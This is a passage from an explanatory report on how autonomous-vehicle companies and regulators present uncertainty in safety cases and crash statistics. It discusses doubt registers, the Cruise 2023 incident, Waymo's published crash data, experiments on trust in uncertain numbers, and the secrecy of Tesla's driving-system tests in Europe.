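A separate confidence argument is a better place for the labels, because the company can explain there who checked them, how, and what the checkers could have missed. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) devotes a whole branch of the safety case to confidence. This branch, one of three pillars in the template, is the argument that the organisation's processes and safety culture justify trust in the rest of the safety case. The other two pillars are the arguments that the vehicle is safe by design and that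 the company deals properly with hazards it discovers in operation.

Wagner and Carlan's employer, Edge Case Research, developed the framework through its work with the autonomous vehicle industry, and the two have published the top nine levels of the argument for others to use. The branch about the organisation is useful because assessors can't check every label and have to rely partly on the people who did. This branch is also easy to write in general terms. A well-run company is less likely to have bad labels, but an assessor can't tell from a description of its safety culture whether anyone looked for pedestrians in the shadows.

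A register of residual doubts lists every doubt the company has decided to accept. Its main advantage is that one entry can refer to several claims. If a video is labelled wrongly, for example, every claim that relies on it is weaker, and an assessor who reads the safety case branch by branch might not notice the connection. But a register kept apart from the argument is easy to ignore, so each claim should also refer to the entries that affect it.

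Waymo has described a safety case table that lists limitations and counter-arguments next to each claim. In the taxi's table, "few tests in low sun" would appear beside "the detector finds pedestrians at crossings", so anyone reading the claim would also see its main weakness. Because a doubt that affects ten claims would have to appear in ten rows, the table works best alongside a register.

*Uncertainty Entangled; Modelling Safety Assurance Cases for Autonomous Systems* (Mjeda and Botterweck, 2020) proposes showing doubt in the GSN diagram itself. It borrows the term "superposition" from quantum physics, where a particle can be in a combination of states until someone measures it. A superposition node stands for a goal whose outcome is still open. The "entangled" nodes below it stand for the possible outcomes, each with a degree of belief, and these degrees add up to one.

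The example is Duckietown, a model town in which small robot cars must avoid toy ducks. The superposition node is the goal of identifying and mitigating the risks from ducks that are hard to detect. One node below it is the claim that all the mitigations have been identified and are sufficient, with a belief of 0.9. The other is the claim that the response to faults includes feedback to an accident log, with a belief of 0.1.

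A robot car can have both sufficient mitigations and an accident log, so the beliefs in these two statements need not add up to one. The notation makes more sense if exactly one of the outcomes can be true. For the taxi, the outcomes could be "the detector misses few enough pedestrians in low sun" and "it misses too many". To meet the overall limit, the detector can miss no more than about 1.6% of pedestrians in low sun. Starting from a flat prior, the 100 tests give a belief of about 0.02 that it misses few enough and 0.98 that it misses too many.

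An assessor would then see the unfavourable outcome in the same diagram as the favourable one, which ordinary GSN does not require. But the diagram would look the same if the 0.02 were an engineer's guess. A subjective opinion avoids this problem by stating uncertainty as a separate number. Mjeda and Botterweck present their idea in a position paper with a toy example, so it is still unclear whether it helps assessors.

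### Two entries in a submission

A register entry can combine an interval, a verbal level and the reasons behind them, since no single form conveys both doubts well. The entries below use the earlier test of 10,000 encounters, in which the detector missed six pedestrians. The checks and responses are invented.

| Field | Doubt about behaviour | Doubt about the argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubt | The detector may miss too many pedestrians in low sun. | The labels may leave out pedestrians in deep shadow whom the detector also missed. |
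| Where it applies | Claim G2 | The link from the test results Sn1 to G2, and every other claim based on the same video |
| What the company knows | The detector missed 4 of 100 pedestrians in low sun (95% interval 1% to 10%). | A second team relabelled 1,000 encounters, chosen at random, and found no omissions. |
| What it doesn't know | How the detector performs when low sun reflects off a wet road | Whether the other 9,000 encounters contain omissions. Five would push the failure rate above the limit. |
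| Confidence | Very low that G2 holds in low sun | Moderate that the labels are good enough |
| Response | Keep the taxis off the road in low sun until a retrained detector has handled 190 new low-sun encounters without a miss. | Relabel every encounter in deep shadow before the taxis carry passengers. |
| When to reopen it | A taxi operates in low sun, or detects a pedestrian late because of glare. | Anyone finds an omission in video from the same labellers. |

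An assessor can check these entries. The figure of 190 comes from the formula for a record without failures, since 3.00 ÷ 0.016 is about 190. It is valid only if the new encounters are independent and resemble those the system will meet in low sun in the city, so 190 encounters at one crossing on one evening would not be enough. The assessor should also ask how the retrained detector performs in ordinary light.

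The entry about labels is too optimistic. If the 10,000 encounters contained exactly five omissions, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 41% chance of including at least one. The second team would have to relabel about 4,500 encounters for a 95% chance of finding one. "Moderate" confidence is therefore hard to justify from the random check alone, and checking all the dark images is a much better use of the team's time. The assessor can reach this conclusion only because the company stated the sample size and how many errors would matter, instead of just saying, truthfully, that "an independent team verified the labels".

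### What assessors can do with the information

Wagner and Carlan write that regulators "often receive incomplete and optimistic views of risk". A specific list of doubts also helps an assessor decide what to examine, which a single confidence score of 0.9 would not. Sidley explains that under the UN rules, authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. An assessor who has read the entries above would take the taxi out in the low light of a winter afternoon and ask for the darkest test images.

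Britain's nuclear and environmental regulators have practised this kind of assessment in a trial. ONR/Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes a series of workshops and a mock safety, security and environment case. One application was the use of AI in structural integrity work. With a mock case, regulators can find gaps in a submission before a real company's money and timetable are at stake.

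British regulators for aviation, shipping, the environment, workplace safety and nuclear sites have also attended a workshop with researchers who develop autonomous inspection robots for use on the ground, under water, in the air and in nuclear plants. Such robots may have to satisfy more than one regulator, as a drone that inspects a nuclear site could concern both the aviation and nuclear regulators. The two may care about different consequences of the same uncertainty. If the drone can lose its position near a large metal structure, the aviation regulator will ask about other aircraft and the nuclear regulator will ask what the drone might hit. A register that records the uncertainty once and lists each consequence separately would keep the two submissions consistent.

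Transport regulators want different kinds of evidence. Morrison wants tests with an objective result, while the UN rules require an argument that an authority then judges. A company that sells in both markets could report its system's handling of low sun to one regulator as a passed track test and to the other as an unresolved doubt. Both reports could be accurate, but only the second regulator would learn about the problem.

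### Why companies hold back

The developer knows more than the assessor because it has the raw data, the failed experiments and the engineers who remember why they changed something. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", and suggests that either the agency or independent experts should check them. Independent review has limits, as the Nimrod safety case showed, and an assessor who sees only documents the company has chosen still depends on the company.

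A single score makes this worse, because the company also chooses how to calculate it. In the earlier example, the same three confidence values gave results between 0.55 and 0.997, depending on how the analyst assumed the claims were related. An assessor who receives a score should therefore also receive its inputs, the formula and the result under at least one less favourable assumption. For the taxi, the company could show how its overall confidence changes if the labels and the test video share faults.

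Being candid can also delay a company's product and lose it money. Suppose that reporting the low-sun doubt would delay approval by two months, but that the company would be suspended for two years if it kept quiet and the regulator found out later. A company that cared only about time on the road would gain from reporting the doubt only if it thought the regulator's chance of finding out was more than one in twelve. Companies have other reasons to be honest, including not wanting to hurt anyone, but a regulator shouldn't depend on those alone.

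Regulators can change this calculation with harsher penalties, although these do little if companies think they won't be caught. Companies are more likely to be caught when regulators can access the vehicles' records, and the UN rules require each vehicle to store safety-related data in a standard, retrievable format. Regulators can also make reporting less damaging to the company. A regulator could approve the taxi for ordinary light and add low sun later, so the company would lose some hours of operation each day instead of two months. This would work less well for a doubt about the labels, because restricting where or when the taxi drives wouldn't avoid a mistake in the test.

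### The crash that Cruise half described

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff met regulators the day after the crash, when senior people at the company already knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, the staff planned to show a video of the crash rather than describe the dragging themselves. Internet problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise told the regulators what they might have missed. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

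California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented its vehicles' safety. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle NHTSA's case over the incomplete reports. In a separate criminal case, it also admitted submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other things. It did not conclude that the staff had set out to deceive regulators at the meetings.

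The missing fact, the dragging, was the most important one for the safety case. Another driver's mistake led to the first impact, but the dragging happened because the taxi tried to pull over to a safer place. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi should have stayed where it was. An argument that treats pulling over as the safe response depends on the assumption that the taxi can correctly identify what it has hit and where that person is. A regulator who heard only about the first impact would have had no reason to question this assumption, and every other Cruise taxi had the same software.

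Showing someone a video is a poor way to report a doubt, even when the video connection works, because the viewer has to notice the important event and understand what it means. The company's engineers could state both in a sentence. Consumer Reports proposes that every incident report indicate whether the system started a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. If the 2023 form had included this question, Cruise would have had to mention the pull-over or answer falsely, and a regulator who read "yes" would probably have asked where the woman was when the taxi began to move.

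## Presenting uncertainty to the public

Unlike an assessor, who can ask for the darkest test images when in doubt about a company's labels, passengers and pedestrians depend on what companies and authorities choose to publish. In the United States, this is mostly evidence about crashes. Anyone can read the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and Waymo publishes statistics based on its own reports. Companies also describe in general terms how they decide that a system is ready, but the public seldom sees a safety case.

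The federal reports are hard for a lay reader to interpret. Companies must report any contact that allegedly causes even slight damage. Waymo calculates that in 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. The reports also leave out the distance driven, so someone who only counted them would see the total rise as the fleet grew, even if the taxis were becoming safer.

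### What Waymo's page shows

Waymo's page solves both problems by focusing on more serious crashes and comparing rates per mile. The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes appears near the top without a range, though charts further down have error bars for the 95% intervals. In another account of the same data, Waymo describes the result as "20x fewer". With only three serious-injury crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 7 to more than 90.

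The results for single cities could also mislead a reader. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for three cities because its taxis had none there. The expected numbers and intervals below follow from the miles and human rates on the page.

| City | Miles driven | Crashes expected for human drivers | Reduction shown | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 100% | 63% to 100% |
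| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 100% | About 0% to 100% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 100% | A 94% increase to a 100% reduction |

The Los Angeles result is strong evidence that the taxis are safer, but the Atlanta result is hardly any evidence. The Atlanta figure looks more reliable than it is because a note on the page states that the charts include only cities with enough miles for a statistical comparison.

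In its charts by type of crash, Waymo prints a percentage only if the difference is statistically significant. Its taxis had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected. That difference isn't significant, so Waymo prints no percentage for it. There are too few crashes to tell whether the taxis are better than people at avoiding head-on crashes, since the interval runs from about 68% fewer to 31% more. But a reader might take the missing percentage to mean that they are no better.

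A significant result means that if Waymo's taxis and human drivers were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in less than 5% of comparisons. Waymo explains significance by saying that "we are 95% confident the result is not due to chance", which is a common explanation but not quite right.

Waymo explains most of the comparison's limits in the questions and answers at the bottom of the page. It says it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its taxi because police records leave out such vehicles too. That makes the comparison fair, but if a taxi braked suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other, the crash would not count. The page also covers only crashes on surface streets, so it omits the taxis that drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. The questions and answers also include the most important caveat, that the record doesn't establish whether the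 system is "safe enough".

Waymo's page is still unusually open. Researchers can download the miles driven in each area and a list that links every crash to its federal report. Waymo (2025) keeps earlier versions of the data, so anyone can see what changed.

Other people can introduce mistakes when they summarise the results. Quartz (2026), citing the Los Angeles Times, described the comparison as one with "human drivers traveling identical routes", but the human figures are weighted county averages. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports the independent IIHS study, but the 68% in the headline is for four cities, including Austin, the one exception.

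### Ranges and hedges in the news

Companies may leave out ranges because they expect people to trust an uncertain number less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports five experiments that tested this belief with 5,780 people, all in a British setting.

In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only the central estimate, some also saw a numerical range, and others saw the estimate with a verbal hedge. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the number and the writers of the report. The table gives the wording for unemployment and the average ratings for all three topics.

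| Version | Wording | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate only | 1,484,000 people | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Range | "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000" | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Verbal hedge | "it could be somewhat higher or lower" | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The hedge clearly reduced trust in the number and slightly reduced trust in the writers. The range had no statistically significant effect on either.

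The second experiment, with 877 people, varied the amount of uncertainty. A range twice as wide did not make the number seem more uncertain, probably because readers could not tell whether a range of 142,000 people was wide or narrow. This is worrying for anyone who wants to show how strong the evidence is, because a company could publish a very wide interval for its accident rate and lose no more trust than with a narrow one.

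Small differences in wording also mattered. In the third experiment, 1,200 people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" after the figure did not significantly reduce trust in it, but adding "±99,000" did, although both give the same range. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on trust because people didn't notice any uncertainty. The fourth experiment used a nationally representative sample and a more divisive subject, migration from the EU. This time, only the explicit verbal hedge reduced trust in the number, and people who disliked immigration reacted to it much as people who didn't.

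To combine the four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues divided each difference in trust by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Verbal hedges reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and ranges by 0.15. If the answers follow a normal distribution, then about 65% of the time a person who saw only the estimate will trust the number more than a person who also saw a hedge. For ranges, the figure is 54%, close to the 50% expected if they had no effect. Trust in the source fell by 0.21 standard deviations with hedges and by a negligible 0.03 with ranges.

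The last experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9%, and one added the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers of that version found the figure a little more uncertain but trusted it, and the statisticians who produced it, as much as other readers did.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, repeated the test with COVID-19 figures, which concerned people's own safety more directly. In an international experiment with 10,519 people, giving a numerical range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

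These experiments don't quite show that numbers are better than words. Readers who saw the range knew that the unemployment figure could be wrong by about 5%, whereas those who saw "somewhat higher or lower" had to guess by how much. People may have reacted to the vagueness of the phrase rather than to the use of words, in which case a precise sentence might do as well as a range. Trust alone is also not a good measure of success because, as Van der Bles and colleagues accept, people can reasonably trust a number less once they learn that it is uncertain. A regulator should want the public to trust a weak figure less than a strong one, and the second experiment suggests that a range alone does not achieve this.

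### From unemployment to a machine that can hurt the reader

People who read about a driverless taxi may be deciding whether to ride in one or let a child cross in front of it, so they may react more strongly to a range that includes bad outcomes than to a range around an unemployment figure. Van der Bles and colleagues say that they did not study emotionally charged topics such as a reader's own risk of cancer, and that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with than uncertainty about a present fact. The earlier research they review is mixed. In studies of cancer risk, presenting uncertainty did not seem to affect how credible people found the information. But Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic found that ranges made some people think an agency was honest and competent, and others think the opposite.

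The source also matters. The BBC's readers already trusted the official statisticians, rating them 5.28 out of 7 on average, and the statisticians weren't selling anything. A taxi company has a service to sell, so readers may see a range as a welcome admission or as a way to hide a bad result. The experiments give little reason to expect trust to increase, because communicating uncertainty never significantly raised it.

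So a company or regulator can be fairly confident that adding a range to a crash rate will not cause a collapse in trust, but should test the wording on the people who will read it. The experiments are much less useful for deciding how to present doubts about the safety argument, because they all concerned uncertainty about a number. Van der Bles and colleagues leave to future research how people respond to information about the quality of the evidence behind a number.

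### Showing a range of accident rates

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its taxis and 3.77 for human drivers. Such rates mean little to most people, and trips are easier to imagine. For every 10 million trips of five miles, Waymo's taxis are involved in about 34 crashes with a reported injury, and average human drivers in about 189 over the same distance. A reader can then see that such crashes are rare with either kind of driver.

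Giving the distance between crashes makes comparisons harder, though it seems just as simple. Waymo illustrates this with two imaginary systems. One goes a million miles between crashes where human drivers go 750,000, and the other goes 500,000 where human drivers go 250,000. Both improve on people by 250,000 miles, but the first prevents a quarter of crashes and the second prevents half.

Suppose that the driverless taxi company has driven 20 million km in its city and had two collisions. With the German figure of one collision per 3.85 million km for human drivers, it could tell the public:

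> The taxis have driven 20 million km in this city, the equivalent of 4 million trips of 5 km. They had 2 collisions. Human drivers would have had about 5 over the same distance. Two is a small number, so luck may have played a large part. If the taxis drove the same distance many times, they might average anything from less than 1 collision to about 7. It is too early to tell whether they are safer than human drivers. The human figure also includes night driving, while the taxis run only by day.

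The company could truthfully have written "62% fewer collisions than human drivers" instead. The longer version includes the range and explains what follows from it, which readers in the second experiment could not work out for themselves. It also gives the main reason the comparison may be unfair.

### Showing doubts about the argument

No range of accident rates can show that the labels on the test video may be wrong. This kind of doubt needs an explanation, and one way to give it is a plain-language summary of the safety case. It should contain the argument's main steps and the weakest of them:

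> The taxis should stop for people at crossings because the cameras detect them from 50 metres away and the brakes can then stop the taxi in time. The cameras were tested on 10,000 filmed encounters with pedestrians. Staff marked every pedestrian they could see in the film, but they may have overlooked people in deep shadow. If the cameras missed the same people, the test made the taxis look safer than they are. A second team is checking all the dark scenes, and the taxis will not carry passengers until it has finished.

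A company could easily write a summary that mentions only the strong parts of its safety case, and few readers could tell. Publishing the full case alongside the summary would let outside experts check it, even though hardly any passengers would read hundreds of pages. *Workshop Report* (McGarry, 2021), an account of a British workshop on trust in autonomous systems, quotes an expert as saying that "nobody reads the terms and conditions". The same expert predicted that people would accept a delivery drone without asking questions until one hit their car. Pedestrians are in a weaker position than passengers because nobody asks for their consent.

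An independent reviewer's verdict helps people who have no time for the argument, or no way to judge it. It needs to include who chose and paid the reviewers, what they looked at, and where they disagreed with the company:

> The regulator chose and paid three reviewers, who read the whole safety case and rode in the taxis for two weeks. They accept the evidence about braking, but not yet the evidence about finding people in deep shadow. They advise against carrying passengers until the company has checked the film. One reviewer also wants a lower speed limit near schools. The reviewers did not examine protection against hacking.

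A single word such as "approved" would be easier to remember but would hide the disagreement. The verdict is also only as reliable as the reviewers, as the Nimrod safety case showed.

The simplest option is a list of what is not known:

> Nobody has tested how well the taxis detect people when low sun reflects off a wet road, so the taxis stay in the depot when the sun is low. The test film was shot in spring and summer, so the company does not know whether the cameras work as well when people wear dark winter coats. A taxi cannot always stop for someone who steps out less than 10 metres in front of it, and the company does not know how often this happens here.

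A list like this makes it harder for a company to claim later that nobody could have foreseen a problem. It also lets residents contribute, since someone who lives beside a crossing may know that children run out of the school gate there. But a company can fill the list with trivial entries, and the list can include only unknowns that somebody has thought of. Adding "unexpected situations may occur" would not fix that and, if the experiments with verbal hedges are any guide, would reduce trust without telling people anything.

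A company could combine all of these on two pages, with the accident range first and the doubts about the argument directly below it. If the doubts were at the bottom of a long question-and-answer page, many readers would see only the favourable number.

### The secret tests of Tesla's driving system

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in Europe to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The system requires a driver who pays attention all the time, so it is not comparable with a driverless taxi. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania followed. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, reports in its *Q&A* (2026) that the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving and that EU member states may vote on wider approval on 15 December. The new name is an improvement, because a driver who takes "full self-driving" literally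 may stop watching the road.

RDW has not told the public how it measured the system's safety or why it was satisfied. According to *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026), RDW says it did its own extensive testing on closed tracks and public roads, and that releasing the details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla had pressed for secrecy since late 2024. RDW says it made the decision itself, not in response to Tesla's request, according to a Chinese summary of the reporting, IT之家's *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026). Regulators in six other countries, including Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refuse to publish test data.

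There are reasonable arguments for some secrecy. A detailed test report might show competitors how a system works, and a company that expected everything to become public might tell the regulator less. People also misuse safety data. Someone could make a good system look dangerous by listing its failed test runs without giving the total number of runs. The mistakes in news reports about Waymo happened even though the correct figures were one click away.

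Secrecy has not prevented misuse in this case, however. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla gave Swedish and Dutch regulators statistics that independent researchers have called misleading marketing. IT之家 explains that Tesla compared crashes in which its own cars' airbags deployed with a national rate for all cars that included minor crashes. A similar comparison would make human drivers look more than twice as safe as they are, because in Waymo's benchmark they have 1.61 airbag crashes per million miles and 3.77 crashes with any reported injury. Tesla also compared its cars with an American fleet whose average age is over 12 years, without mentioning that newer cars are safer anyway. RDW says it did not rely on these statistics.

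Tesla has since released figures from Europe. Reuters reports that between April and August, cars using the system had 12 collisions in the five countries and manually driven cars had 627, in data covering more than 100 million km. These counts can't be compared without the distance each group drove. If the manually driven cars went about 52 times as far, the two rates would be equal. Even a fair comparison would measure the system together with its driver. If drivers took over whenever the car was about to make a mistake, the collision rate could be very low even if the system often made mistakes. Figures on how often drivers had to intervene, and why, would therefore be at least as useful.

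The case for disclosure is that people who share the road with these cars can't judge the decision without it. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, told Reuters that RDW's test procedure and results should be public. Frank Mutze of ETSC said that without them, the public has to trust that RDW did the necessary work. RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, said, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively" (ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*). In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC also objects that the committee that could approve the system across the EU meets in private.

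Outsiders can still criticise what they can see. *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the Swedish transport authority wants the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removes its ability to exceed speed limits, an objection that doesn't require secret test results. But only people with access to the tests can properly question the argument for the approval, for example by asking whether RDW tested enough encounters with cyclists in the rain.

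The case for disclosure seems stronger, at least for RDW's own tests. Tesla's source code and design details can stay secret, but the number of kilometres driven, the situations tested, the pass marks and the number of failures would help competitors little. RDW could publish these with an explanation of what it did not test. The only detailed figures now public are from Tesla, which has an interest in making them look good. RDW says it checked the system independently but withholds its results.
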